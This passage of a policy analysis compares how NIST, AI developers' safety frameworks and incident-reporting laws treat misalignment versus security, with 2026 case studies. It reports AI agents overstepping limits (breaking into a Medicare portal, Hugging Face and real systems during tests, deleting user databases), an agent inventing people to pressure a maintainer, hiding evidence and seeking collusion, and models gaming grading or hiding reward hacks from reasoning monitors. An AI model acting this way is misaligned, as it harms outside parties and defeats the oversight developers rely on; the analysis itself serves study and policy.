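Mallah wants NIST to treat advanced agents as untrusted by default. He argues that the main defence should be fixed rules outside the model, because software that does not reason cannot be deceived. He considers having one AI supervise another useful only as a supplement, since a model able to fool people may be able to fool its supervisor. *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, gives more weight to AI-based defences. It recommends combining fixed controls with "dynamic, reasoning-based defenses" and mentions fine-tuning as a way to protect models from prompt injection.

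Fixed rules can block forbidden actions, but in Mallah's own account, the synthetic insider does its damage through permitted ones. Someone still has to use judgement to notice the pattern in those actions.

Although Mallah's main concern is misalignment, he asks mostly for restrictions and adversary-focused measures. His five research priorities include detecting models that behave differently under evaluation and making shutdown reliable, but not training models to have better aims. CAISI had asked about security practices, so the omission may be weak evidence of what the institute would recommend elsewhere. But it shows how a consultation's title can steer even a sympathetic respondent towards containment.

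### What NIST did next

NIST largely followed the advice to extend its cybersecurity guidance. *Key Practices*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published in October 2026, covers agents that exceed their instructions and links most of its recommendations to entries in the Cybersecurity Framework. Eight of the ten technical controls have such a link, and one refers to NIST's guide to cybersecurity incidents. The remaining control, giving agents clear instructions about their task and its limits, has no reference.

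This supports both sides of the argument about extending old guidance. Cybersecurity already has categories for nearly everything the agencies wanted to do to contain an agent that doesn't follow instructions. But it has no obvious category for making sure that the agent understood its task, probably because conventional software doesn't have to interpret one.

Other work since the request has focused on attackers and access. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continues a NIST series on how to identify agents and decide what they may do. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin et al., 2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, updates NIST's classification of attacks on AI. According to a NIST notice (2026), the new edition focuses on attacks on agents. The categories describe an attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge, so they don't naturally cover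 a model that does harm on its own.

NIST has no comparable classification of how uncompromised agents go wrong, and CAISI, which raised the subject, may not be able to write one soon. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported in November that CAISI had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House.

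## What do AI companies' safety frameworks guard against?

The companies that build the most advanced models each have a safety framework, which names the abilities that could make a model catastrophically dangerous and explains what the company will do when a model has them. Standards bodies have not yet classified misalignment, but the frameworks already treat misuse, theft and misalignment as separate problems, so they mostly avoid the confusion that a single label can cause. The frameworks' rules are still firmer for misuse and theft than for misalignment, probably because nobody yet knows how to measure a model's aims.

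### Which dangers the frameworks name

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current in early December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) reached version 3.1 in April. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is older, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, produced a Chinese counterpart. The laboratory applied the first version of this framework to existing models in *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025).

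These are the main dangers that each covers:

- Anthropic: chemical and biological weapons, misalignment in high-stakes settings, and automated AI research. These are the three threat models in its August 2026 risk report, though the list is not exhaustive, according to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a forum post.
- OpenAI: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself.
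- Google DeepMind: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control.
- Shanghai AI Laboratory: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems.

The table counts these dangers by where the harm mainly comes from.

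| Framework | A user | A thief | The model itself | More than one source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | 3 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 9 | 0 | 6 | 2 |

Automated AI research is hard to classify because it could let a misaligned model influence its successors, but could also give criminals a more dangerous model before anyone has prepared for it. Google DeepMind used to list it separately but merged it with misalignment in April, so it counts here as part of loss of control.

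Four of the six dangers that come from the model itself are in the Chinese framework. The three American companies together list only two, compared with six that come from users.

The zeros for theft are misleading. No company lists theft of a model as a dangerous capability, because it isn't something the model does. But a thief with the weights can retrain the model to remove its refusals, which makes every danger in the "user" column worse. The companies therefore require stronger protection for the weights as a model becomes more dangerous.

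Some capabilities also increase the danger from more than one source. OpenAI sets two thresholds, "High" and "Critical", in each of its three categories. A model reaches the Critical level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A criminal could direct such a model to attack someone, but the model could also do so without being told to. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, OpenAI said it was strengthening its safeguards because preliminary evidence suggested that its forthcoming model Astra might reach the Critical level, and because its own models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face.

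### Locks on the weights and limits on the model

An older Anthropic policy, version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), shows most clearly how companies use "safety" and "security". In it, Anthropic promised not to train or release a catastrophically dangerous model without "safety and security measures". It called the whole scheme "AI Safety Levels" and used "security" for one half of each level. That half was a security standard for protecting the model's weights from theft, and the other was a deployment standard for what people could do with the model once Anthropic released it.

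Google DeepMind makes a similar split between security mitigations and deployment mitigations. OpenAI has "security controls" to prevent theft and "safeguards" to limit harm from the model's behaviour. It divides the safeguards into those against malicious users and those against a misaligned model. Under all three frameworks and the EU's code of practice, a chatbot giving weapons advice to a terrorist is mainly a safety failure.

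Misalignment does not fit neatly on either side of this split. The table of contents of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists weight security among the interventions that could block a misaligned model, together with sandboxes and reviews of proposed code changes. The security that Anthropic needs against thieves is therefore also part of its defence against its own model. Anthropic can make this connection because it asks what each measure would stop, whether the heading says "safety" or "security".

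Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI use "risk" in their English title instead of "safety" or "security". In their "E-T-C" analysis, evaluators consider the environment in which people will use a model, the source of the threat, and the capability that makes the harm possible. An evaluator who considers all three can't easily overlook a threat that comes from the model.

### What developers have to show about misalignment

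| Framework | What prompts action | What follows | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Each risk report | A published argument that the risk is acceptable | The company, with rules for outside review |
| OpenAI | A High or Critical result in a tracked category | Safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group |
| Google DeepMind | A capability threshold for loss of control | An assessment of the risk, and further mitigations | The company's own governance bodies |
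| Shanghai AI Laboratory | A yellow or red line | Stronger mitigations past yellow, and suspension past red | The developer |

OpenAI's rules for misalignment are the loosest of the four. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a risk qualifies for a threshold only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI defines "severe" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It puts risks that don't yet meet all five criteria into "research categories", which it studies without setting thresholds. Four of the five research categories concern what a model might do by itself: working for long periods without supervision, copying itself, hiding its abilities, and undermining safeguards. The fifth is nuclear and radiological weapons.

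Misalignment still matters under OpenAI's framework once a model reaches a threshold for something else. The company may then need to show that the model would not cause severe harm on its own initiative. OpenAI suggests several arguments, including that the model cannot act autonomously, that it reliably follows instructions, that monitoring would catch it, and that the surrounding system would prevent the harmful action. Only the argument about following instructions concerns alignment, while the others rest on the model's limited ability or on restrictions.

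The newsletter post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* described the 2025 version as clearly better than its predecessor, which had a single sentence on alignment. The newer version accounts for misaligned models being used by OpenAI's own staff. But the post also called the framework "totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", partly because OpenAI does not say how confident it must be that a safeguard works. That objection is fair, because the framework's phrase "sufficiently minimize" could mean a one-in-ten chance of failure or one in a million.

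Google DeepMind has thresholds for misalignment, but they measure a model's ability. In the September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework*, the lower of two levels applied to a model that understood its situation and could get round basic oversight well enough that the company could not rule out its undermining human control. The framework suggested automated monitoring in response, for example of the model's written reasoning. Google DeepMind had no settled remedy for the threshold at which a model's reasoning could no longer be monitored effectively. It said that further mitigations might be needed and that developing them was a matter for research.

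The Shanghai laboratory goes furthest in measuring misbehaviour with tests. Its yellow lines are early warnings, and its red lines mark unacceptable risks. In 2025 the laboratory found no model past a red line, but some reasoning models had crossed yellow lines for self-replication or for deception and scheming. An update, *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), reassessed five of the areas and added experiments on agents that go astray as they extend their own memory and tools. The framework is voluntary, like the pledge that Chinese companies signed in 2024, and a red line is probably less of a burden for a research institute than it would be for a company with a product to launch.

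OpenAI's practice now goes further than its safety framework. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, commits the company to tracking and disclosing such behaviour, and was published with six reports. *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes keeping models in sandboxes during research, testing their alignment when staff use them, and protecting against both misuse and misalignment after release. These are real additions, but a company can change its practice more easily than a published threshold.

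In every case, the developer judges its own model. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, welcomes several of the April changes but calls the new governance section "thin" and criticizes the limited accountability to outsiders. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, describes a Financial Times report, which OpenAI denies, that in July the company disbanded the team responsible for its assessments.

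### How the promises have changed

Anthropic published the first of these policies in September 2023. The company promised to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of capability, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI. OpenAI (2023) followed that December with a framework covering cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and model autonomy. Google DeepMind (2024) covered autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research.

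Safety frameworks at first treated misalignment mostly as a question of how much a model could do alone. Google DeepMind (2025) added deceptive alignment to the second version of its framework. In deceptive alignment, a model hides aims that conflict with its developers'. That September, the company made misalignment a separate type of risk. Anthropic was slower to apply such rules. In October, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that the company's policy had so far come into force mainly for human misuse. They assessed misalignment to practise for obligations that might apply later.

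Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). The new version gives misalignment a much larger place but is less binding. It separates recommendations for the whole industry from what Anthropic will do on its own, and relies more on published goals and risk reports than on the old promise to pause. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer paused while others went on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

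### What Google checked in Gemini 4 Argon

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) best shows how a framework works in practice. Despite the joint title, Google assesses misuse and loss of control in separate chapters. About 40 pages cover misuse and the safeguards against it, and at least 30 cover loss of control, so Google gave misalignment serious attention too.

In the chapter on loss of control, Google compared the model with its capability thresholds and then considered the wider risk from automated AI research. It found no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole, although AI was automating some of the work with people still involved. Google also assessed the overall risk of losing control and stated the assumptions behind its conclusion. A separate alignment assessment covered specification gaming, cheating and overreach, which roughly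 means a model doing more than anyone authorised.

Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that the model did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests built to tempt it, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. The sabotage tests are reassuring only if the model did not recognise them as tests. Google also checked for deliberate underperformance in its tests for weapons knowledge. This is a sensible precaution because a model that hid its abilities could make a misuse assessment wrong as well.

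Google's most useful evidence comes from a mistake. In a small training run that was not part of any production model, it had accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for showing signs of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a shortcut instead of doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of forum comments, quotes the results:

- Features of the model's answers that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common.
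- Words about hacking in its reasoning became 61% less common.
- The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the 26% is a fair measure of how many hacks there were, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the change.

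A company that looked only at the model's reasoning would have thought its training was working. Google could tell it wasn't because it also checked the model's answers. Checking answers can't detect a hidden aim that has not yet affected any of them. Google's experience is a good reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and to be careful with any misalignment threshold based on a model's own statements.

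### Why METR agreed that Anthropic's risk was low

Anthropic's August 2026 report tests a different approach. Instead of a threshold for misalignment, it presents eight claims that together are meant to show that catastrophic harm is unlikely. They fall into roughly three lines of defence:

- The models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to do serious harm without being caught.
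- The misalignment that Anthropic knows about would probably do little harm, and severe misalignment that it doesn't know about is unlikely.
- If a model did attempt something catastrophic, the company's monitoring and restrictions would have some chance of preventing it.

The remaining claims are that Anthropic has considered enough ways things could go wrong and that nobody is likely to have made a model misaligned on purpose.

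Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have unknown, severe misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. But if such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its defences would prevent a catastrophe.

The "very unlikely" judgement rests on four kinds of evidence: experience with earlier models, experiments in which researchers designed training to produce misalignment, the details of how Anthropic trained these models, and its alignment tests. Each supports a weaker conclusion on its own, but together they can make a strong case if they are independent. If each halved the odds of hidden misalignment, for example, all four would cut the odds by a factor of 16. If instead all four relied on tests that a model could recognise, one failure could undermine them all. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations that models may recognise tests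 more often than it believes.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, reviewed this argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, as a best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

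Agreement on these grounds does not last, because an argument from limited ability gets weaker with each release, whereas alignment training might go on working as models improve. METR had much more access to Anthropic's data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, and again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low. But it thought that the models Anthropic had in mid-July might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

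The October review was fairly brief. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, without the deeper access that METR had in November, so the review is more a check on Anthropic's reasoning than an independent test of its models. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but removed nothing, and METR made only minor changes at Anthropic's request.

The company also asked Claude, its own model, to review the assessment. Claude's review might expose a gap in the argument, but it can do little to show that Claude is trustworthy.

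Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing evidence against itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI blogger Zvi picks out several lapses that the company disclosed, including training directly on misaligned behaviour during a production run and exposing models' written reasoning to pressure from grading. The grading lapse matters particularly given Google's accident, because Anthropic may have taught its models to leave things out of the reasoning that its monitors read.

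### Why misuse and theft get firmer rules

Companies can usually state a misuse threshold as a comparison. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biological and chemical weapons if it gives novices meaningful help in making a known threat, beyond what the tools available in 2021 offered. Researchers can test this by giving one group of novices the model and another group only older tools, then comparing how well they do on safe stand-ins for the dangerous work. People may dispute the result, but it is clear what the test measures. Protection against theft is even easier to test, since a company can hire people to try to steal the model's weights.

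Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes a goal that the company could have publicly failed to meet. In February 2026 it set itself the goal of being as good at finding jailbreaks as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined, who earn rewards for getting past its safeguards. It built an automated system, compared the system's findings with those of bounties that ran from April to September, and declared the goal complete in October, almost three months early. Cheng observed that autumn that the roadmap contained no goal for alignment. Anthropic may still have been doing alignment work, but the absence suggests that a comparable target is hard to write.

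The AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are "no settled methods" for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine or seize control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training has improved a model's aims or just taught it to do well on the benchmark. The companies largely agree. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, writes that preventing misuse depends on safeguards and how developers test them, while keeping control depends on careful training, how well developers can see inside a model, and their willingness to hold it back.

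Whether a risk can be measured explains the pattern better than whether it comes from people. Mass manipulation usually involves a malicious user, but Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that OpenAI removed it from the framework in 2025 and chose to handle it through rules for users and monitoring. OpenAI also put nuclear weapons, an obvious security concern, in the research categories with self-replication. If the company simply favoured threats from people, both mass manipulation and nuclear weapons would have thresholds.

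But difficulty of measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because Google DeepMind and the Shanghai laboratory set thresholds for manipulation and for harm from the model itself with the same imperfect science that OpenAI had. Cost may matter too. Constantin reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to its computing costs. A rule against misalignment may also slow the company's own research, whereas a rule against misuse mostly limits customers. And if a company sets thresholds only for risks that can be measured, a risk that nobody can measure never gets one, and the company has less reason to develop the measure.

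OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models improve. Under such a rule, a developer would have to stop training if it could not explain why continuing was safe. This would not require anyone to measure a model's aims, and an outsider could at least check whether the developer had stopped.

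## When an AI agent breaks in and nobody attacked it, what kind of incident is that?

In 2026, several AI companies had to explain incidents in which their agents broke into computer systems, or tried to, without being told to. These were smaller than the catastrophes that the companies' safety frameworks are meant to prevent, but the owners of the systems still had to deal with them as cybersecurity incidents. The developers sometimes agreed with that label and sometimes called the behaviour misalignment, which few laws require anyone to report. The best-documented case is a breach of an Australian government website. The new AI laws would probably not have required the developer, OpenAI, to report it, because nobody died and nothing valuable was lost. Ordinary cybersecurity rules fit the case better, but they require the victim to report it.

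### A question about medical spending

On 18 June 2026, researchers at OpenAI asked an internal model to look into public spending on medicine. When websites repeatedly blocked its requests, the model looked for ways around the blocks. It got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a public portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance. The model read public and non-public files and wrote files to the server, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026), a transcript of Anthony Albanese's remarks in New York three months later.

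The damage seems to have been slight. The portal holds statistics on topics such as spending, and Albanese knew of no evidence that the breach had affected any individual, though the investigation was still under way. *Australian prime minister says OpenAI agent accessed government health website* (Compton, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own review found no sign of access to patient records.

The delay caused more anger than the breach. The dates below come mostly from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

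| Date in Australia | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach, after a review of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff find the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell the national cyber security centre |
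| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the Australian AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |
| 24 September | Albanese announces it |

Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts OpenAI's delay at nearly three months. The company may have been unaware of the breach for almost eight of those twelve weeks, but the other four are harder to excuse.

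OpenAI also reported the incident in an odd way, by emailing an address where the public can report security flaws. The email described a "security vulnerability", though it did explain that an OpenAI model had used the flaw to read program files and create a small test file. An outsider who had only found a flaw would report it this way, but OpenAI's own agent had already used it to get in. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the message. Albanese told Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that both the delay and the manner of the notification were unacceptable.

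Albanese's own department took charge, through a taskforce that includes the AI Safety Institute and the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the country's cyber and electronic intelligence agency. The taskforce is to decide whether existing procedures suit "AI-related cyber incidents". The government also asked for advice on whether anyone had committed an offence. The law firm Sparke Helmore discusses such cases under both criminal and privacy law. A prosecutor might struggle, though, because computer offences usually depend on what a person knew and intended.

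ASD had already dealt with a milder case in August. An AI assistant booked gym classes for its user further ahead than the rules allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not undo. ASD (2026) presented this as an example of the "goal misalignment" risks in its guidance on agents. The agency evidently gives advice on incidents that involve no attacker.

### Tests that reached real people

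On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that some of its own models, including Mythos 5, had gained unauthorised access to real systems during pre-release cybersecurity tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

This explains how the models reached real systems but not why they continued once they were there. In an alignment assessment of the incidents, Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation. Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely and still took offensive actions. The company called the behaviour misaligned but narrow. The models had stuck to the exercises they were given, had sometimes tried to stop, and had not worked with other agents or concealed evidence.

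The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a worse experience with the same model. To compare two simulated networks on which agents practise hacking, it carried out 122 runs with seven models. It left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to find out what the models could do at their best. AISI's *Incident Report* records 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, in ten of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

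In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. One agent also left messages offering to collaborate with others on the same exercise. In AISI's test, then, Mythos 5 concealed evidence and sought out other agents, neither of which Anthropic had seen in its own incidents.

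The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no harm to anyone. Its security team had noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI then investigated the matter itself, and no regulator took over. It told GitHub, which hosts the project, and contacted the other people affected. It is also arranging an outside review by METR.

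AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise legitimately. AISI also had not told the agents to leave real people alone, because it thought alignment training made this unnecessary. But some agents misbehaved even when they had everything they needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI does not know to what extent the agents understood that their targets were real, and it warns against drawing conclusions about ordinary use from a few events under such permissive conditions.

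The law firm Pinsent Masons quotes AISI as calling the case "a serious security incident", but AISI is analysing it from both cybersecurity and alignment perspectives. Its remedies so far are tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and better-designed tests.

### Two procedures in one company

OpenAI has treated similar behaviour differently. When its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the company followed a conventional security procedure and went public the next day, SiliconANGLE reports. When other agents wrote roughly 18,000 posts on a disused German-language wiki, OpenAI regarded this as another example of misalignment and did not announce it. Reuters found that the company's leaders had known about the incident for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

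The distinction is reasonable, since Hugging Face had systems to repair and customers to warn, while the wiki had been dormant. But OpenAI conceded that neither it nor the industry had a standard for reporting misalignment, and the company published a voluntary one in September. Some safety researchers had already told Fortune (2026) that they doubted a voluntary scheme would be enough.

A reporting scheme also depends on the company noticing what its agents do. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, which involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them "critical" but took months to discover and disclose them, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026).

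### Would the law have required a report?

The table applies five sets of rules to the Medicare breach, even though European and American rules may not cover an Australian server.

| Rules | Does the breach count? | Closest category | Who must report, and to whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Probably not | Serious harm to property, or infringement of fundamental rights | The developer, to the AI Office |
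| EU code of practice | Possibly | Serious cybersecurity breach | The developer, to the AI Office, within five days |
| California's SB 53 | No | Loss of control that causes death or injury | The developer, to the Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | No | As in California | The developer, to a state office, within 72 hours |
| FISMA, the US law on federal information security | Yes, if a federal agency had owned the portal | Loss of confidentiality and integrity | The agency, to CISA, within an hour |

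Under the EU AI Act, an incident is serious if an AI system leads to one of four results: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The definition does not require an attacker, so an incident caused by misalignment can qualify. But as far as anyone knows, this breach had none of these results. If investigators had found that the agent read patients' records, the fundamental rights category might have applied.

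The voluntary EU code is stricter about break-ins. Signatories, including OpenAI, have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after becoming aware of it, and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The five-day category includes cyberattacks in which the company's model was involved. If this one was "serious" and OpenAI learned of it on 12 August, a report was due by 17 August. The report would have to cover the dates, the harm, the chain of events, the company's response and the causes. But it would go to regulators, so OpenAI could have met the deadline without telling Services Australia until September.

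The wiki posts probably fit neither deadline, as The Next Web points out, since they involved no breach and no measurable harm.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk comes about, which means roughly that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage.
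- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

The last comes closer than anything else in these laws to a duty to report misalignment for its own sake, because it does not require any damage. It still would not cover the Medicare agent, which got past an Australian website's blocks but is not known to have deceived OpenAI. It might not even cover the agent in the British test, since the people that agent tried to fool were outsiders. When an incident does qualify, the developer must report the date, why it qualifies, what happened and whether it arose from the company's internal use of the model.

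New York's legislature first passed a broader definition, which covered a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" if this was evidence of a greater risk of critical harm. The Medicare agent's behaviour fits those words well, although OpenAI could have disputed that it was evidence of greater risk. Lawmakers later replaced the definition with one close to California's but kept a shorter deadline. The law takes effect in January 2027.

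US federal cybersecurity rules give the clearest answer. FISMA defines an incident as an event that jeopardises the confidentiality, integrity or availability of information or a system "without lawful authority", or violates the law or an organisation's security policies. If the agent had entered a portal belonging to the US Medicare programme, the breach would have counted whatever the agent was trying to do, because it read non-public files and wrote to the server without permission. The agency running Medicare would have had to tell CISA how the incident had affected its systems and data.

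OpenAI, however, would have no duty under FISMA to tell the agency. CIRCIA, a separate law on critical infrastructure, also puts the duty to report on the organisation that suffers the incident. The AI laws put it on the developer, who is more likely to know, but they mostly require reports only after deaths or grave damage. A quiet break-in by an agent can therefore go unreported, because the developer does not have to disclose it and the victim does not know it happened.

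### When the agent had permission

The Medicare agent had no permission to enter the portal, but many agents cause damage using access they were given. Anthropic and Microsoft had this problem in mind when they complained to NIST about existing definitions of an incident. Wallsten and Lam identify these as the definitions in FISMA and SP 800-61, NIST's guide to handling security incidents.

The difficulty lies largely in the words "without lawful authority". In July 2026, users of GPT-5.6 Sol reported that it had deleted their files and entire working databases, according to *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026), an entry in an international incident monitor. If this happened at a federal agency, the data would no longer be available, but an employee would have given the agent access, and security staff would find no stolen password or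 intruder.

Permission to edit files is arguably not permission to destroy them. An agency could also forbid agents to delete data without approval, and a deletion would then violate policy and count as an incident. But whether it counted would depend on whether the agency had foreseen the mistake. The newer "control incident" that NIST, NSA and CISA defined in October has a similar limit, because it applies when an agent compromises restrictions that its operator has set.

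The deletions are easier to classify under the monitor. Its automatic classifier labelled them an "AI Incident" because the harm was real and the system's malfunction and misalignment had caused it. The label has no legal force, but the reasoning is sensible, and whether the system had permission matters only as part of the cause.

### Lettuce and the case for separate records

The OECD blog post *When it comes to AI incidents*, which gives its writers' views and not the organisation's, argues that records of safety and security incidents need different information. The OECD has a common framework for reporting AI incidents, and the standards bodies ETSI and ISO are considering building on it. But the bloggers fear that security specialists will not adopt it as it stands.

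The bloggers point out that contaminated lettuce can kill "without anyone attacking the food supply". Investigators want to know where it grew and who else ate from the same field, and a form full of questions about a poisoner would hinder them. The bloggers have seen security professionals make a similar mistake by demanding detailed attack documentation for incidents involving robots or human rights.

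Security staff need information that the common form leaves out. The bloggers compare two failures of facial recognition. In the first, a system fails to recognise people with certain features as human. In the second, people alter their features so that a security camera does not see them. For the second, security staff need to know how easy the trick is, how many people know it and whether other products share the weak component. Who reads the report also matters, because publishing a flaw helps defenders if attackers already know it, but helps attackers if few people know it and it has not been repaired.

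The bloggers mainly suggest that the two communities share one incident form, with extra fields for security incidents, though they would accept parallel procedures. Every incident has a date, a system and a harm, and a shared form lets people count and compare incidents. The bloggers also want a clear way to reclassify a safety incident as a security incident, because staff often can't tell at first whether an event has exposed a vulnerability.

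A single form seems better for agents, but the extra fields should apply whenever an incident reveals a weakness that somebody could exploit. The bloggers define a security incident by the presence of an attacker, so the Medicare breach would count as an accident and nobody would fill in those fields. Services Australia needed that information, because a criminal could also have used the hole in its portal. For agents, the form should also have fields for the task, the agent's tools and permissions, and any record of its reasoning.

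### What the European Commission is asking

The European Commission's inquiries into agents that escaped from tests at OpenAI and Anthropic were still informal in early December 2026, while officials assessed the companies' replies. One obstacle is the AI Act's exemption for research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Lawyers who favour a broad reading can argue that lawmakers meant to exempt exactly this kind of safety test of an unreleased model, and that companies might test less if every failed test could lead to a fine.

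Lawmakers did make an exception for "testing in real-world conditions", to which the Act can apply. They had planned trials in mind, so the exception is a poor fit for an agent that gets out of a simulation by accident. A case like the Medicare breach would fit better, because OpenAI sent that agent onto the open internet on purpose. But the exception was written for trials of a system in its intended use, and OpenAI could say it was only doing research.

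Developers often remove a model's usual safeguards during tests, as AISI did, so the exemption may leave the riskiest period with the least legal supervision. American authorities may act first by other means. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face breach, and 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be kept.

### Looking only for an intruder, or only for a fault

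Open Forum's *Running amok* recounts that Hugging Face at first took the break-in for a deliberate attack by another AI laboratory, presumably a Chinese one. That was a sensible guess from the victim's side, and the first steps would be the same for an attack or an accident: shut the agent out, repair the hole and check what it touched. But investigators who keep looking for an enemy will ask who gained from the attack and which government was behind it. A journalist asked Albanese the second question about Medicare. The developer had the useful evidence, which was the agent's task and the transcript of its run.

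A hunt for an intruder also stops too early. It ends when the culprit is caught, but thousands of copies of a model may be running on other tasks with the same tendency. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by searching back through what it described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Investigators can also rerun the incident with one detail changed, as Anthropic did, which is impossible with a human intruder.

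OpenAI made the opposite mistake. On 27 June, weeks before it disclosed the Hugging Face breach, a security tool flagged suspicious activity on the company's network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that staff traced the activity to OpenAI's own agents and decided the evaluation could continue. A month earlier, another team had seen agents using the internet without permission. In its technical report, OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, and says it is still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents.

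People who treat the incident only as a malfunction may also overlook what the agent leaves behind. In the British test, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier one had created. OpenAI reports that its model used an access credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public view. Retraining the agent that left it would not have cancelled the credential, and a human criminal could have used it just as easily.

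## Does the merged word push misalignment towards measures meant for adversaries?

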